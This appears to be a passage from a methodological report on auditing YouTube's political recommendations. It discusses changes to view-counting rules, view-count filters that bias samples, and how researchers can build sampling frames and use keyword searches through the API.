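This suggests that recommendations can follow a viewer's opinion on one question even when party makes little difference. It doesn't show whether they favour the majority's opinion. In *YouTube more likely to recommend election-fraud videos to users already skeptical* (2022), Bisbee called for more research on recommendations "on an issue-by-issue basis".

### A test with lopsided issues

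A direct test would use issues on which polls show a large majority, label each video's position, and compare recommendations with the polls. A search found no YouTube audit that does all this, though one may exist. The German audit that began with pressing political topics used a poll to choose them but didn't label the videos' positions. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Bindas and colleagues, 2026) found that recommendations generally reinforced the user's stance, but it studied TikTok and didn't compare recommendations with majority opinion.

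*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also used individual issues. Nearly 9,000 people took part in experiments on a site resembling YouTube, and more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarising effect on their attitudes. The researchers chose the recommendations themselves, so the experiments can't show which side YouTube would favour.

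An audit could use three types of account for each issue: one with no history, one that has watched videos supporting the majority's position, and one that has watched videos opposing it. Suppose 80% of the public supports a policy and equal numbers of videos support and oppose it. The table gives invented results for three recommenders.

| What recommendations follow | Support for the majority: no history | Support: majority-side history | Support: minority-side history |
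|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's side only | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Majority opinion only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 95% | 40% |

In the last row, viewers on the majority's side get 95% of their recommendations from their own side, compared with 60% for viewers on the minority's side. This 35-percentage-point gap measures how much better the recommender serves the majority. It would be zero if recommendations followed only the viewer's side.

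Half the issues should have a majority on the left and half a majority on the right. If the difference averaged 20 points when the left was in the majority and 6 when the right was, the average of 13 would estimate the advantage of being in the majority. The 7 points by which each figure differs from that average would reflect a lean towards the left.

The audit would then have to establish whether popularity caused this advantage. It could draw samples of YouTube videos weighted by views, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for TikTok, to estimate how much majority-side content would be recommended based on popularity alone. The sampling pool should include videos that the accounts didn't see, so that past recommendations don't determine which videos are available for comparison.

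Choosing the issues would be difficult. When nearly everyone agrees about something, few people may bother to make videos defending it, while the minority makes many. A news report may also assume the majority's position without arguing for it, so the researchers would need a separate label for such videos. Questions about values or spending would be safer than questions about disputed facts, such as whether an election was fraudulent, because YouTube's policies may reduce recommendations for one side of a factual dispute.

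The poll should also match the audience. If 75% of US adults support a policy but only 55% of those who watch political videos on YouTube do, recommendations that are 60% supportive would underrepresent the national majority and slightly overrepresent the majority among those viewers. Asking poll respondents whether they watch such videos on YouTube would provide both baselines.

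## What does a view count measure?

Most audits of YouTube measure popularity by view counts, and the test outlined above would use them too. YouTube has changed what counts as a view twice since March 2025. Under any of its rules, the public count doesn't show who watched, how they found the video or whether they agreed with it, so 100,000 views may not mean that 100,000 people chose to watch.

### The counting rules

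YouTube used to count a view of a long video if someone clicked to watch it, or if it started by itself and they kept watching past the first few seconds. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, points out that when YouTube announced the latest change, it did not say how many seconds the old rule had required. The 30-second threshold in YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* determines when an advertiser pays for a view of a long ad, not when an ordinary video gets a view.

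Until 31 March 2025, a Short had to play for a certain number of seconds to count as a view, according to Google's notes for software developers. Since then, YouTube has counted a view every time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. On 24 August 2026, it began counting views from the first frame in all formats.

| Period | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 March 2025 | A click to watch, or playback past the first few seconds | Playback for a certain number of seconds |
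| 31 March 2025 to 23 August 2026 | As before | Every start or replay |
| From 24 August 2026 | Every start, from the first frame | Every start or replay |

YouTube now counts it as a view if someone rests the pointer on a thumbnail and the video begins to play, according to its blog post on the latest change (2026). A thumbnail that doesn't play is still only an impression. YouTube calls the older measure an "engaged view".

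View counts from before and after a change in the counting rules aren't comparable. PPC Land found no mention of any plan to recalculate old views, so the total for a long video uploaded in June 2026 includes views counted under two different rules. Downloading the data doesn't help, because the interface researchers use returns the public count, according to PPC Land's guide to YouTube's metrics. Engaged views appear in YouTube Analytics, where channel owners see figures for their own videos.

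Counted views can greatly exceed engaged views. Rijo (2026), in *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%*, reports that engaged views trailed counted views by 36 points across 84.2 million views of podcast episodes. If that means 64 engaged views for every 100 counted ones, the new count is 56% higher than the old one would have been, not 36%. The difference is probably smaller for videos that people mostly find through search or links, because those views start with a deliberate click.

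The new rule also makes views a worse baseline for audits. Suppose YouTube shows two Shorts about a referendum a million times each. Seven in ten people keep watching the Yes video, but only two in ten keep watching the No video. Both videos have a million views, but the Yes video has 700,000 engaged views and the No video has 200,000. An audit that divided each side's share of recommendations by its share of views would get a ratio of one for both sides, because views would mostly record what YouTube had recommended.

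YouTube says the change did not affect its recommendations, so the popularity that researchers can see may now differ more from the popularity that influences the recommender.

### Where views come from

Channel owners can see how viewers found their videos, but the categories listed on YouTube's help page do not cleanly separate recommendations from other sources. The last column of this table is a judgement based on YouTube's descriptions.

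| Category | What it includes | Did the recommender choose the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Browse features | Homepage, subscriptions, Watch Later lists, trending pages | Sometimes |
| Suggested videos | Suggestions beside or after a video, links in video descriptions | Usually |
| Shorts | The Shorts viewing experience | Usually |
| YouTube search | Search results | No |
| External sources | Websites and apps that link to the video or embed it | No |
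| Direct or unknown | Typed addresses, bookmarks, signed-out viewers, unidentified apps | Unclear |
| YouTube advertising | The video shown as an ad | No |

Outside researchers see only a video's total views, but a single link from another website can account for much of that total. In *Who Watches (and Shares) What on YouTube?*, Abisheva, Garimella and colleagues (2013) describe a short film clip that got more than 100,000 views in a day after the singer Justin Bieber tweeted it to 40 million followers. They studied 15 million tweets that shared YouTube videos, and found that final views rose more than proportionally with early shares. This doesn't prove that sharing caused the extra views, since people share appealing videos more. Twitter, now X, has also changed a lot since 2013.

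Parties can also buy views through ads. According to YouTube's page on engagement metrics, unskippable ads add to the public view count, and an ad in the Shorts feed adds a view as soon as it starts. PPC Land reports that YouTube has since revised its method for counting ad views without describing the new one. A high count on a campaign video may therefore partly reflect the party's advertising budget.

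Some views are fake. YouTube tries to discard views from computer programs and "low-quality playbacks", such as one person playing the same video in several windows. It may freeze or correct a count while it checks, so a count that a researcher downloads soon after an upload may change later. YouTube doesn't say how many fake views it misses.

### The claim that recommendations drive 70% of viewing

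The best-known estimate of the recommender's influence dates from January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, spoke at CES, a technology trade show. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) reported that recommendations drove 70% of watch time. CBS News' *CES* (2018) gave the figure as more than 75%, while VideoNuze's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*, a version of the same story, gave more than 70%.

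The claim soon changed in a more important way, from watch time to views. Cheddar (2018), summarising an interview with Mohan at the same show, said that recommendations drove 70% of views. The two measures can differ greatly. If a person watches 50 recommended videos for seven minutes each and 50 others for three minutes each, recommendations account for 70% of watch time but only half of views.

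Mohan's figure is now almost nine years old and predates Shorts. It also covers all of YouTube, so the share for political videos may differ. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' US desktop records, recommendations could account for at most about half of the views of political channels. Even if 70% is correct, people would not necessarily watch 70% less without recommendations, because they might find similar videos in other ways.

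### Views that flow between videos

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019), in *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, made an independent estimate for music. They tracked 60,740 videos by 4,435 artists from English-speaking countries on Vevo, which distributes record companies' music videos on YouTube. Every day from 1 September to 2 November 2018, they recorded each video's views and YouTube's non-personalised list of relevant videos.

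In Wu and colleagues' study of music videos, the most viewed 10% got 93.1% of all views. They also divided the videos into four equal groups by view count and found that videos in every group linked most often to those in the top group. In Roth and colleagues' audit, recommendations mostly led to videos with similar view counts. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues studied only music.

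To estimate how many views these links produced, Wu and colleagues used a model that works roughly as follows:

predicted views today = views expected from the video's own past week + Σ (link strength × today's views of each video that links to it)

Link strength represents the chance, from 0 to 1, that someone watching one video will go on to another it links to. Suppose a video with 10,000 views today links to a second video with a strength of 0.05. The model attributes 500 of the second video's views to that link. If it predicts 2,000 views for the second video, the link contributes 25% of them.

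By this method, recommendation links contributed 31.4% of an average video's views, and 85.9% of that contribution came from other videos by the same artist. The estimate covers 13,710 videos that had at least 100 views a day and links that lasted throughout the nine weeks. The model with links had about 10% lower prediction error than a neural network that used only past views, which is some evidence that the links carried useful information.

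However, the model estimated clicks from view counts, not from click data. When Adele released "Hello" in 2015, views of five of her other videos jumped at the same time, including three that "Hello" did not link to directly. Some people may have searched for her older songs. If two linked videos both gain views for a reason like this, the model may wrongly attribute the increase to the link and overstate the influence of recommendations.

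However, Wu and colleagues did not count views from the homepage as recommendations, so their estimate leaves out one of the main places where YouTube recommends videos. Partly for this reason, their figure of 31.4% of views doesn't contradict Mohan's figure of 70% of watch time. They mention a 2010 measurement in which YouTube's recommendations contributed less than 30% of views.

Links between videos may matter less in politics, where fewer people play several videos by the same person in a row. Even in music, a video could be very popular when few others linked to it. "Cuando Te Bese", a Spanish-language song by the American singer Becky G, averaged 2.4 million views a day, yet only one other video in the dataset linked to it. Wu and colleagues suggest that its viewers came from Spanish-language videos outside the dataset, or that recommendations were not its main source of views.

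### Views and approval

Even if every view came from a deliberate click, the video with more views would not necessarily have more supporters. The table gives invented figures for two videos about a new tax.

| | Video for the tax | Video against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Public view count | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Views from other countries | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Repeat views within the country | 20,000 | 5,000 |
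| People in the country who watched | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Viewers in the country who disagreed with it | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Viewers in the country who agreed with it | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The video supporting the tax has two-thirds more views, but the video opposing it reached more people in the country who agreed with its message. Even the agreement of these 40,000 people is weak evidence of majority opinion, because people who choose to watch a video about a tax may not be typical of the public.

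Outside researchers can see only the data in the first row of this table. YouTube gives channel owners an estimate of how many different people watched, but the public count includes repeat views, so someone who replays a Short five times adds several. The count can also miss people. PPC Land notes that three people who watch a video together on one television add only one view.

The size of a channel affects its views as well. A channel with two million subscribers gets 100,000 views if 5% of them watch a new video once. A channel with 20,000 subscribers would get only 20,000 views if all of them did. The smaller channel's video would look less popular even though its audience was far more enthusiastic.

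A video's style may also attract views. *Anti-Elitism Gets the Views* (Erhard, 2026) links anti-elitist rhetoric in German parties' YouTube videos to greater popularity. Anti-elitist messages accuse politicians, the media or other powerful groups of failing ordinary people. These messages often claim to speak for the majority, so their popularity is easy to mistake for proof that the majority agrees.

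A link like this could have other explanations. Supporters might watch these videos repeatedly, opponents might watch them out of alarm, or YouTube might recommend them more because they hold viewers' attention. If the party that uses this rhetoric most also has the largest audience on YouTube, its videos would get many views whatever their content. Comparing anti-elitist videos with other videos from the same party would help separate the effect of rhetoric from that of channel size.

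### The effect of a video's age

Older videos have had more time to collect views. Suppose two political videos each gain 1,000 views a day. One went up 10 days ago and has 10,000 views, while the other went up 200 days ago and has 200,000. If a researcher keeps only videos with at least 100,000 views, the older one stays in the sample and the newer one drops out, although people are watching both equally often.

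Dividing each count by the video's age solves the problem in this example because both videos gain views at a steady rate. But many videos get a burst of views when they first appear and fewer later. If a clip from an election debate gets 50,000 views in its first ten days and 100 a day after that, its average is 5,000 a day on day 10 and only 345 a day on day 200. Comparing such videos by views per day would give newer ones an advantage, as total views do for older ones.

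A video's age may also affect where its views come from. In Wu and colleagues' music data, the number of links to a video correlated more strongly with its views for videos uploaded in 2009 (0.64) than for those uploaded in 2018 (0.27). They suggest that recommendations may become more important as videos get older. Political videos may not follow this pattern, since an old song can still attract listeners after most people have lost interest in a debate from the same year.

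A fairer comparison would use each video's views at the same age, such as ten days after upload. Researchers would have to record these counts at the time, because the public count shows only the current total. For now, the change in counting rules complicates this comparison too. In early December 2026, the old rule would apply to the first ten days of a 200-day-old video, while the new rule, which counts views from the first frame, would apply to all ten days of a ten-day-old video.

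## What does a view-count filter do to a political sample?

Researchers also use view counts to choose which videos to study, keeping only those above a threshold, such as 100,000 views, or near the top of a ranking. Whether this filter makes sense depends on whether they want to describe exposure or supply.

It is reasonable to start with popular videos when measuring whether voters see more Yes or more No videos about a referendum, because videos that almost nobody watches hardly affect the answer. But a view-count filter would exclude most of the evidence about which side's supporters upload more videos, since a video with ten views counts as much in that comparison as one with ten million.

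Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, argue that research on YouTube has a "consumer-side bias" because it treats what people watch, not what they upload, as important. They still think it makes sense to use the most viewed videos in studies of influence or popularity. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, say that studies of recommendations or exposure have to use unrepresentative samples, but that many would benefit from a random sample for comparison.

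### How few videos pass common thresholds

YouTube offers no way to pick videos at random, so McGrady, Zheng and colleagues developed their own (*Dialing for Videos*, 2023). Their program randomly guessed the 11-character code in a video's web address and kept the codes that led to a public video. Each success took more than a billion guesses, according to Zuckerman and McGrady, and a university computing cluster needed months to find about 10,000 videos. The team then used this sample to check a much faster method, which searches YouTube for the first few characters of a code, and got similar results.

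McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, used the faster method to collect 246,381 videos between September 2023 and March 2024. Language-detection software identified 33,772 of them as English with enough confidence for the researchers to use them. The last column of this table is an estimate based on the shares of views the study reports for the top 0.1%, 1% and 10% of videos.

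| Threshold | English videos above it | Share of all views of English videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 views | 14.1% | over 98% |
| 10,000 views | 3.67% | at least 90% |
| 100,000 views | 0.86% | about 83% |
| 1 million views | 0.11% | about 55% |

A filter at 100,000 views would therefore remove more than 99% of the videos but only about a sixth of the views. Views are probably more concentrated than this, because the most viewed video in the English sample had at most 19 million views, so the sample missed the rare videos with billions.

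More recent figures are similar. Zuckerman and McGrady give a median of 41 views for YouTube as a whole and estimate that it had 19.4 billion public videos in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the research firm Omdia, 29 billion at the end of 2025. Omdia also found that the least-watched 99% of videos account for 9% of viewing time. On TubeStats, the public dashboard that Zheng and colleagues run, a video with 150 views ranks above about two-thirds of all videos.

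The median English video in the "News & Politics" category had 159 views, about four times the median for all English videos. But a threshold of 100,000 views is still about 630 times the "News & Politics" median.

Many of the videos that a filter removes were never meant for a large audience. The random samples include condo board meetings, homework assignments and messages to friends. A recording of a meeting serves its purpose if the ten people who missed the meeting watch it. A researcher studying attempts to persuade the public may have good reason to exclude such videos, but view counts are a poor way to do it, because filtering by them also removes persuasion attempts that few people watched.

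### When both sides upload equally

A filter would do less harm if it removed the same proportion of each side's videos, but even a modest difference in views between the sides can make it remove a larger share of one side's. The effect is easiest to see with the base-10 logarithms of view counts, where 3 stands for 1,000 views and 4 for 10,000.

Imagine that two sides of a debate upload equal numbers of videos, and that the log views of each side follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The proportion of a side's videos that pass is:

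proportion above the threshold = 1 − Φ((log threshold − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the first example, both sides have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of a side's videos are within a factor of ten of its median. The first side has a mean of 3.0, which corresponds to a median of 1,000 views, and the second has a mean of 3.3, which corresponds to about 2,000. At a threshold of 100,000 views, 2.3% of the first side's videos pass (1 − Φ(2.0)) and 4.5% of the second side's pass (1 − Φ(1.7)), so the second side makes up 66% of the sample.

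In the other example, both sides have a mean of 3.0, but the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. Its typical video is no more popular, but more of its videos get very few or very many views.

| Sample | Second side's share, with higher typical views | Second side's share, with more varied views |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 50% | 50% |
| Above 1,000 views | 55% | 50% |
| Above 10,000 views | 60% | 56% |
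| Above 100,000 views | 66% | 68% |
| Above 1 million views | 72% | 82% |
| All videos, weighted by views | 67% | 76% |

A stricter filter makes the second side look more dominant in both examples, though the two sides upload equally. The calculation doesn't depend on which side most people agree with. If the second side represents 30% of the public, a sample of videos with over a million views would make a minority look like a large majority. The French audit suggests this can happen in practice, since Figeac and colleagues recorded far more recommendations for far-left figures than for centrists, whose candidate won the first round.

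The size of the distortion depends on how widely view counts vary. The English sample is roughly consistent with a standard deviation of 1.4. If both sides had that standard deviation and means of 3.0 and 3.3, the second side would make up 59% of the videos above 100,000 views, not 66%.

Real distributions can also differ in less regular ways. McGrady and colleagues found that English and Hindi videos had almost the same median views (38 and 37) but very different numbers of hits. The next table shows what a filter would do to a sample with equal numbers of English and Hindi videos.

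| | English | Hindi | English share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos above 10,000 views | 3.67% | 2.45% | 60% |
| Videos above 100,000 views | 0.86% | 0.51% | 63% |
| Videos above 1 million views | 0.11% | 0.11% | 50% |
| Average views per video | 7,644 | 10,763 | 42% of views |

A 100,000-view threshold would produce a mostly English sample, even though Hindi videos got more of the views, so the sample would misrepresent both supply and exposure. Part of Hindi's lead in views comes from a single video with about 35 million, but without it the Hindi average would still be higher than the English one, at roughly 8,700. If the languages were political movements, a researcher could reach the opposite conclusion about which one dominated by changing the threshold or by adding up views instead of counting videos.

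### When a filter misses exposure too

A view-count filter suits a study of exposure only if, for each side separately, the videos it removes have few views in total. One party might have 500 videos with 20,000 views each and another five videos with two million each, giving both ten million views. A filter at 100,000 views would remove all of the first party's videos and none of the second's.

A sample meant to describe what people watch should also weight each video by its views. Otherwise, a video with 110,000 views counts as much as one with 11 million. Another option is to measure viewing directly, as *Political content and news are polarized but other content is not* does with about a million visits to YouTube videos by 1,874 US adults. Each visit counts once, so the study doesn't need a view-count threshold.

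### Samples that the recommender helped to choose

A view-count filter can hide the bias a study is looking for, because recommendations helped produce the views. For example, 1,000 Yes videos and 1,000 No videos might be equally appealing, so that 5% of the people shown each one click on it. If YouTube shows 40 of the Yes videos and 20 of the No videos two million times each, and shows the rest far less, those 60 videos each get 100,000 views from recommendations and pass the filter.

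Yes videos now make up two-thirds of the sample. If they get two-thirds of the recommendations in a later audit, their amplification ratio is 1 relative to the sample, which looks neutral, but 1.33 relative to uploads. The ratios differ because the recommender had already raised the view counts of Yes videos, so filtering by views included that earlier bias in the baseline.

Viewers clicked on Yes and No videos equally often when shown them. But someone who used this sample to judge public demand could wrongly conclude that viewers want more from the Yes side, because the sample contains twice as many popular Yes videos as popular No videos.

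How much this matters on YouTube depends on how strongly its recommendations favour videos that already have views. Zuckerman's blog post *How big is YouTube?* says that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. According to Movieguide, YouTube says it doesn't prioritise videos with many views over those with few, and a spokesperson said that every channel starts from "the same blank slate". Both accounts could be right, since a recommender that learns from what people watch can favour popular videos without using view counts directly.

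### False patterns among popular videos

Filtering can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can occur when both traits help a video pass the filter. In the invented figures below, half of the videos from small channels are angry in tone, and so are half of those from large channels. Anger and a large channel each make a video more likely to reach 100,000 views.

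| | Calm videos that pass | Angry videos that pass | Angry share of the filtered sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small channels | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Large channels | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 67% |

A calm video from a small channel is unlikely to pass the threshold, so the small-channel videos that remain are nearly all angry. A researcher who saw only the filtered videos would wrongly conclude that small channels are much angrier than large ones. If anger also made videos from large channels ten times as likely to pass, the angry share would be 91% for both, and the false difference would disappear. The sample would still greatly exaggerate how angry the videos are overall.

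If large outlets get views through their existing audiences, while independent commentators with small channels get them mainly through provocative videos, a sample filtered by view count will make those commentators look more extreme as a group than they are.

Some researchers select channels by subscribers instead of views. Smith and colleagues did this for the Pew walks because one viral video can give a channel a high view total. A subscriber threshold still filters for popularity, so it can produce patterns that don't hold for the whole site. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) covered a week of uploads from channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. English-language videos had a median of 13,316 views in their first week, compared with 3,028 for videos in other languages. But in the random samples that McGrady and colleagues drew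 about five years later, the English median was almost the same as those for Spanish, Hindi and Russian, and the English average was the lowest of the four. The two studies covered different periods and sets of languages, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

Either kind of filter affects small and new channels most. A party that opens its channel a month before an election may have no video above 100,000 views, and a study of how parties use YouTube could record it as absent even if it uploaded every day.

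### Hidden filters

A sample can favour popular videos even if the researchers never set a threshold. Zheng and colleagues warn that YouTube's search engine may return only videos above some level of popularity, and that samples built from keyword searches contain too many popular videos. A set of political videos that starts from a search for "immigration" may therefore exclude videos below a threshold that nobody outside YouTube knows.

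Researchers can also easily underestimate a sample's bias towards popular videos. *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) analysed videos found by crawling YouTube. The sample included many videos with few views and some with none, so the researchers expected little or no bias towards popular ones. But the median was 3,161 views, compared with 115 in Roth and colleagues' small random sample from about two years later.

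Videos with no views made up about 0.02% of the crawled sample and 3.6% of the random English one, which is another sign that the crawled sample may underrepresent unwatched videos. Some of that gap may reflect changes in what people upload, but finding a few unwatched videos in a sample doesn't show that it includes enough of them.

### The top 100 podcasts

The Shorenstein Center's analysis of podcasts used YouTube's top 100 list as its filter. The list changed during the study period, so 157 podcasts qualified. A popular sample was a reasonable choice because the researchers wanted to learn what people consume, and platforms guard their audience data.

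The list's rules narrow the sample further. When YouTube introduced the list, Tubefilter reported that the list ranked shows by watch time, counted only videos their creators had labelled as podcasts, and left out clips and Shorts. An ordinary news report or a party's campaign speech wouldn't count, however many people watched it.

Ranking by watch time also favours long shows. If 100,000 people watch two hours of a three-hour episode, the show gets 200,000 hours of watch time. If 180,000 people watch all of a one-hour episode, that show gets 180,000 hours and ranks lower. The researchers then measured topics mainly by running time, which again favours long episodes.

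They partly made up for this by also counting how many podcasts mentioned each topic, so that a few talkative hosts couldn't make a topic look widespread. Conflicts in the Middle East and true crime took up the most time, while gender and lifestyle topics came up on more shows.

A sample doesn't need to represent all of YouTube to show which popular shows carry a message. For example, the researchers found that negative content about vaccines came largely from a handful of podcasts hosted by comedians. That is useful to anyone concerned about the reach of such content, regardless of what smaller channels upload.

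Content opposing the Iran war made up 56% of the running time of coverage of Middle East conflicts. This figure doesn't measure uploads or viewing, and a poll would be needed to show whether most Americans opposed the war.

Collider bias could affect the finding that opposition to the war crossed party lines. If opposing the war attracted viewers, right-leaning podcasts that opposed it would have been more likely to make the list than those that supported it. Right-leaning podcasts as a whole could then have been more supportive of the war than the popular ones. This is less of a concern if most of the shows already had large audiences before the war, since their position on it would have had little effect on whether they qualified. Comparing the right-leaning podcasts on the list with those just below the top 100 would help show whether this bias occurred.

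### The most viewed videos from each party

Roth and colleagues filtered their political starting videos differently, taking the ten most viewed videos from the channels of 13 French and 13 German parties that stood in the 2019 European elections. They decided against random videos because these might give too much weight to "insignificant videos with an extremely limited audience".

Choosing the top videos within each channel is more likely to keep small parties in the sample than a fixed view threshold is. The German videos had a median of 111,000 views and a minimum of 299, and the French ones had a median of 33,000 and a minimum of 116. A threshold of 100,000 views would have kept more than half of the German videos but fewer than half of the French ones, and could have removed some parties altogether.

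The filter suits Roth and colleagues' study of where recommendations lead from videos that people watch. They found that recommended videos tend to have similar view counts to the video they appear beside, and this finding doesn't require the starting videos to be typical of what parties upload. But it may not hold for the many political videos with only a few dozen views.

The same set of videos would be a poor basis for comparing the parties. A party with 20 videos and one with 2,000 both contribute ten, so the sample reflects neither how much each party uploads nor how much of its content people watch. A party's ten most-viewed videos may also differ from the rest. If attacks on opponents get more views than explanations of policy, a party that mostly explains its policies could look as if it mostly attacks its opponents.

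## How should political videos be sampled?

Sampling political videos well takes five steps: state the target population, build a list of eligible videos (the sampling frame), draw a sample from it, weight the results, and check whether they change with the view threshold. Building the frame is the hardest step, because YouTube doesn't publish a list of its videos and its search engine returns only some of them.

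### State the target

The target is the set of videos or views that the result should describe. "Political videos on YouTube" is too vague a target. A study of supply could target "every public German-language video about the referendum uploaded from 1 May to 9 June, each counted once". A study of exposure could target "every view of those videos by people in Germany before the vote", which needs different data because public view counts don't show where viewers live.

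The researcher should also decide in advance whether a comedian's monologue or a neutral news report counts as political. If one side relies on comedy and the other on speeches, that decision could change the result more than any view threshold.

### Build a frame

A channel list works best when the target group's members are known, such as the official channels of every party on the ballot. When they aren't known, *TubeCensus* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) offers a much larger list. The researchers extracted more than 106 million channels from the Internet Archive's saved copies of YouTube pages, and they estimate that these channels produced at least 30–36% of all YouTube videos.

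The list covers prominent channels best and stops at the end of 2023, so it would miss the channel of a party founded in 2025. It also has no labels showing which channels are political. If one channel in 1,000 were political, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about ten political channels. A practical sampling frame could therefore include every official party channel and known news outlet, plus a random sample of the rest.

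Commercial lists have a similar bias. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) drew 1.4 million channels from a list compiled by the analytics site Social Blade, which probably favours popular channels. About 3.3% of the channels had disappeared roughly three months later, so it's best to collect the videos soon after drawing the channels.

Sampling random video identifiers, as McGrady and colleagues did, gives the least biased sample of the videos available on YouTube, but few of them will be about any one subject. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) gathered 515,999 videos in a similar way. If one upload in 100,000 were about a particular referendum, a sample of that size would contain about five such videos.

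Donated watch histories suit studies of exposure. In *We, the EU, and 1064 Danes decided to look into YouTube*, David and Seiling describe a project based on the histories of 1,064 people, and interface's *The Tree of Complexity* used data that volunteers donated in Germany's DataSkop campaign in 2021. Picking entries at random from such histories automatically weights videos by how often donors watched them, so a video watched 100 times is 100 times as likely to be picked as one watched once. Donated histories are a poor sampling frame for studies of supply because they omit every video that no donor watched, and weighting can't restore those videos.

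| Frame | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Official channel list | Supply from parties and candidates | Everyone without an official channel |
| Large channel list | Supply from many kinds of creator | New and obscure channels |
| Keyword search | Finding current videos on one subject | Older videos, and an unknown share of new ones |
| Random identifiers | Supply across all of YouTube | Too few videos on any one subject |
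| Donated histories | Exposure among the donors | Videos that no donor watched |

### What a keyword search leaves out

Most researchers who study a particular issue start with a keyword search through the YouTube Data API, Google's official way for programs to access YouTube data. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested how well this works. Every week for six months from April 2024, they searched for the same eleven phrases, including "Ukraine war", "Geert Wilders", "Obesity" and "Mukbang" (videos of people eating large meals).

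The API returns at most 500 videos per query, so they ran a separate query for each day of uploads since 15 October 2023. If each query returned every matching video up to that limit, this method would miss videos only on days with more than 500 matches.

The search returned more videos from recent days than from earlier ones. For both "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang", it returned around 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and about 20 or fewer for each earlier day. Most or all of the videos it left out were still on YouTube. The same three-stage pattern appeared for most of the search phrases.

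To show what this means for a political study, Rieder and colleagues searched five times for "European Parliament election". Each search covered the month before voting ended on 9 June 2024. The last column counts only videos whose title, description or tags mentioned both Europe and elections.

| Date of search (2024) | Videos found | Videos that mentioned the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 8,354 | 2,105 |
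| 15 July | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| 19 August | 635 | 500 |
| 23 September | 621 | 491 |
| 28 October | 610 | 485 |

A researcher who waited ten weeks would have lost 92% of the results and 76% of the relevant ones. Of the ten most viewed videos in the first search, nine appeared in the second but only five in later ones. Rieder and colleagues had expected videos with more views to stay in the results, but found no such pattern.

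Repeating a search also produced different videos. A search for mukbang videos from one week found 2,407. The same search a week later found only 775 of these, plus 1,510 new ones, and a third search added another 1,437. Together, the three searches found 5,354 different videos from that week, more than twice as many as the first alone.

Sort order also affects which videos a search finds. By default, the API sorts by relevance, which found 72,767 videos for the election phrase over the whole study, but only 17.2% mentioned the subject. Many of the rest were about Indian elections or British immigration policy. Sorting by date found 8,933 videos, of which 57.6% mentioned the subject. Because sorting by relevance still found more than twice as many matching videos, Rieder and colleagues recommend using it and then filtering by keyword, except for subjects with a huge number of uploads.

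A second audit, *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That* (Efstratiou, 2025), covered older events, such as the Brexit referendum and the 2014 World Cup. Efstratiou ran identical searches 16 times over 12 weeks, with a separate query for every hour of each 28-day period. For some topics, the first and last sets of results shared only about 46% of their videos. The 500-video limit can't explain this, because no hourly query returned more than 31 videos.

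The number of results is also a poor measure of how many videos exist on a subject. Efstratiou's searches returned an average of 507 videos about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, and 503 about the World Cup. The API's estimates of how many videos matched were about 40,000 for the Higgs boson and nearly a million for the World Cup. Those estimates are unreliable, since they seem to ignore the dates specified in the search, but the two subjects are unlikely to have attracted equal numbers of videos.

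This could badly distort a comparison between parties. In Rieder and colleagues' date-ordered searches, the number of videos fell little or not at all for three less prominent politicians' names. If a large party's results fell from 450 videos a day to 20 while a small party kept all 20, a late search would make the two parties look equally active.

Efstratiou also found that videos with more likes came up in more of the 16 searches. This conflicts with Rieder and colleagues' result, although they tested only one subject. The effect was weak, and all the video and channel traits Efstratiou tested explained only a small part of the variation. If the effect is real, keyword search mildly favours popular videos, so a sample can be skewed towards them before the researcher applies any view threshold.

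Researchers who need to use search can reduce these problems by searching within 20 days of upload and repeating the search. When Rieder and colleagues searched for one day's videos about "chatgpt" ten times in a row, they found 773 videos instead of 456. Efstratiou recommends searching for narrower topics and shorter periods, because searches with fewer potential matches gave more consistent results. Both audits suggest starting from channels where possible. Efstratiou found that requests for specific identifiers didn't have this inconsistency, so it is better to get a channel's videos from its list of uploads than by searching within the channel.

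### What YouTube offers researchers in 2026

By default, Google allows 100 search calls a day through the YouTube API, plus 10,000 units a day for most other calls, many of which use one unit each. Each search call returns a page of 50 results, so collecting 500 videos for each day of a 30-day campaign would take 300 calls, or three days' allowance, for a single search phrase.

Academics can apply for a larger allowance. According to YouTube's *How it works*, its Researcher Program is open to accredited universities in 60 countries, including the United States, and covers public information about videos across the site. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) had an allowance of one million a day. But a larger allowance doesn't make search results complete. The paper's search for "cats" returned only 597 videos, and its search with no keyword returned 251.

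YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* let researchers label videos by perceived political affiliation. Participants must try to send YouTube a copy of each publication seven days in advance, though YouTube has no say over the content. Participants can't share the data with anyone else. The same search may not find the same videos again, so other researchers may be unable to reconstruct the sample.

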